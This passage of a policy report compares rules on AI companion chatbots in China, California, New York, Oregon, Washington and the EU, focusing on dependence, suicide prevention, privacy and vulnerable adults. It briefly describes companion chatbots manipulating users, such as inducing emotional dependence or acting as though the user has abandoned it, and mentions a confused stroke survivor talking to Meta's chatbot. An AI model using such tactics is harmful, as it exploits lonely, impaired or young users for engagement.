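The ban on imitating relatives could have protected a confused widow from believing that her late husband was speaking to her, but it could also have denied comfort to a widow who knew he was not. The final rules let adults decide whether to use such imitations, but keep the general ban on manipulating them.

The change to emergency contacts extends a protection for older people to everyone. A 50-year-old with early dementia who is about to send his savings to a fraudster now has the same claim to an alert as an 80-year-old, but the provider has to notice the danger first.

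According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the highest fine is only about $30,000, which would not trouble a large company. The authorities' power to stop a service matters much more. Latham & Watkins also think the rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down their custom personas on the day the rules took effect, ten days after announcing the change. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. Some people lost chatbots modelled on dead relatives, even though the regulators had dropped the draft's ban on imitating the relatives of older users. Smaller apps kept running, and Doubao's owner, ByteDance, sent users to another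 of its apps, which is built around personas.

### American state laws

The United States has no federal law like China's. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI whenever a reasonable person might mistake them for a human. Operators must have procedures to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Users known to be minors get a break reminder every three hours and protection from sexually explicit material.

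New York's companion law, S3008C, defines a companion similarly. It requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer. Both laws are in force and cover adults as well as children. Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027. They focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, and for minors they also restrict manipulative tactics, such as a chatbot acting as though the user has abandoned it.

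Just Security describes no specific protection for adults with cognitive impairment in any of these four laws. Under California's disclosure rule, an operator might not have to say again that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would realise it from a small label or an absurd remark, even though someone with dementia might not. General laws against fraud or the abuse of vulnerable adults may still help that person, but usually only after they have lost money or come to harm.

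Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes the CHAT Act, a federal bill on companion chatbots that is also aimed at protecting minors. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companions for safety and limit harm to children and teenagers. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

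### Bans, required features and detection

The table compares the rules that were in force in December 2026.

| Rule | Which adults it protects | What it mainly requires | Must the company look for dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(b) | Those vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | No exploitation that causes significant harm | No |
| China | All users of companion services, with extra duties towards older people | No inducing of dependence; notices, emergency contacts, safety assessments | In effect, yes |
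| California, SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots | Disclosure and suicide-prevention procedures | No |
| New York, S3008C | Users of AI companions | Reminders, detection of suicidal thoughts, crisis referrals | No |

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Fudan University researcher 辛 (2026) contrasts the assumptions behind the Chinese draft and the two American laws. American lawmakers treat AI as a neutral tool and leave adults to decide how close to get to it, except in extreme situations such as suicide. Chinese regulators assume that people in close relationships with AI are vulnerable.

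A ban on exploitation leaves companies free to make assistants kind, which is good for the many older people who like them that way. But the authority has to prove that exploitation changed someone's behaviour and that this change led to harm. That would be difficult in a case about warmth alone, because a friendly tone has had inconsistent effects in experiments.

Rules that require specific features are much easier to enforce. An inspector can use a chatbot for two hours and see whether a notice appears. However, a company can show every notice on time and still have users who cannot stop using the chatbot, and it is doubtful how much such reminders help.

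A duty to detect dependence comes closest to addressing the problem, but it requires companies to decide what counts as dependence, and long hours of use are not enough to show it. Just Security points out that even China's safety assessments do not treat dependence as a separate category. They may detect it only indirectly, for instance through data on how long people use a service.

### Vagueness, privacy and the focus on minors

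Critics find the Chinese rules vague. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that companies would find it extremely difficult to put the draft's duties towards vulnerable users into practice. The final text still does not explain when ordinary conversation becomes continuing emotional interaction. A writing assistant, for example, can become a confidant even if nobody designed it to be one. Faced with this uncertainty, the largest companies removed whole features, which was safer for them than judging which users were too attached.

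Detecting dependence means monitoring some of the most private conversations people have. China's rules require companies to protect this information and, with some exceptions, forbid them to pass it to third parties without the user's consent. But the company still has to examine the conversations for signs of distress, dependence or financial loss. False alarms could also lead to calls to relatives about things users wanted to keep private.

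The law focuses on minors for practical reasons. Age gives a clear dividing line, and the law already restricts what children can do, whereas adults are entitled to make unwise choices. But this focus leaves out many people at risk. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) object that the final rules identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and propose considering mental condition as well.

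Their proposal would fit the evidence better than an age limit, but a company would have to know about a user's condition. It could ask for medical records or infer the condition from conversations, but either would worsen the privacy problem. A narrower duty could apply when users mention a condition themselves, as Thongbue Wongbandue did when he told Meta's chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. This duty would not cover people who say nothing, but it would not require companies to investigate anyone's health.
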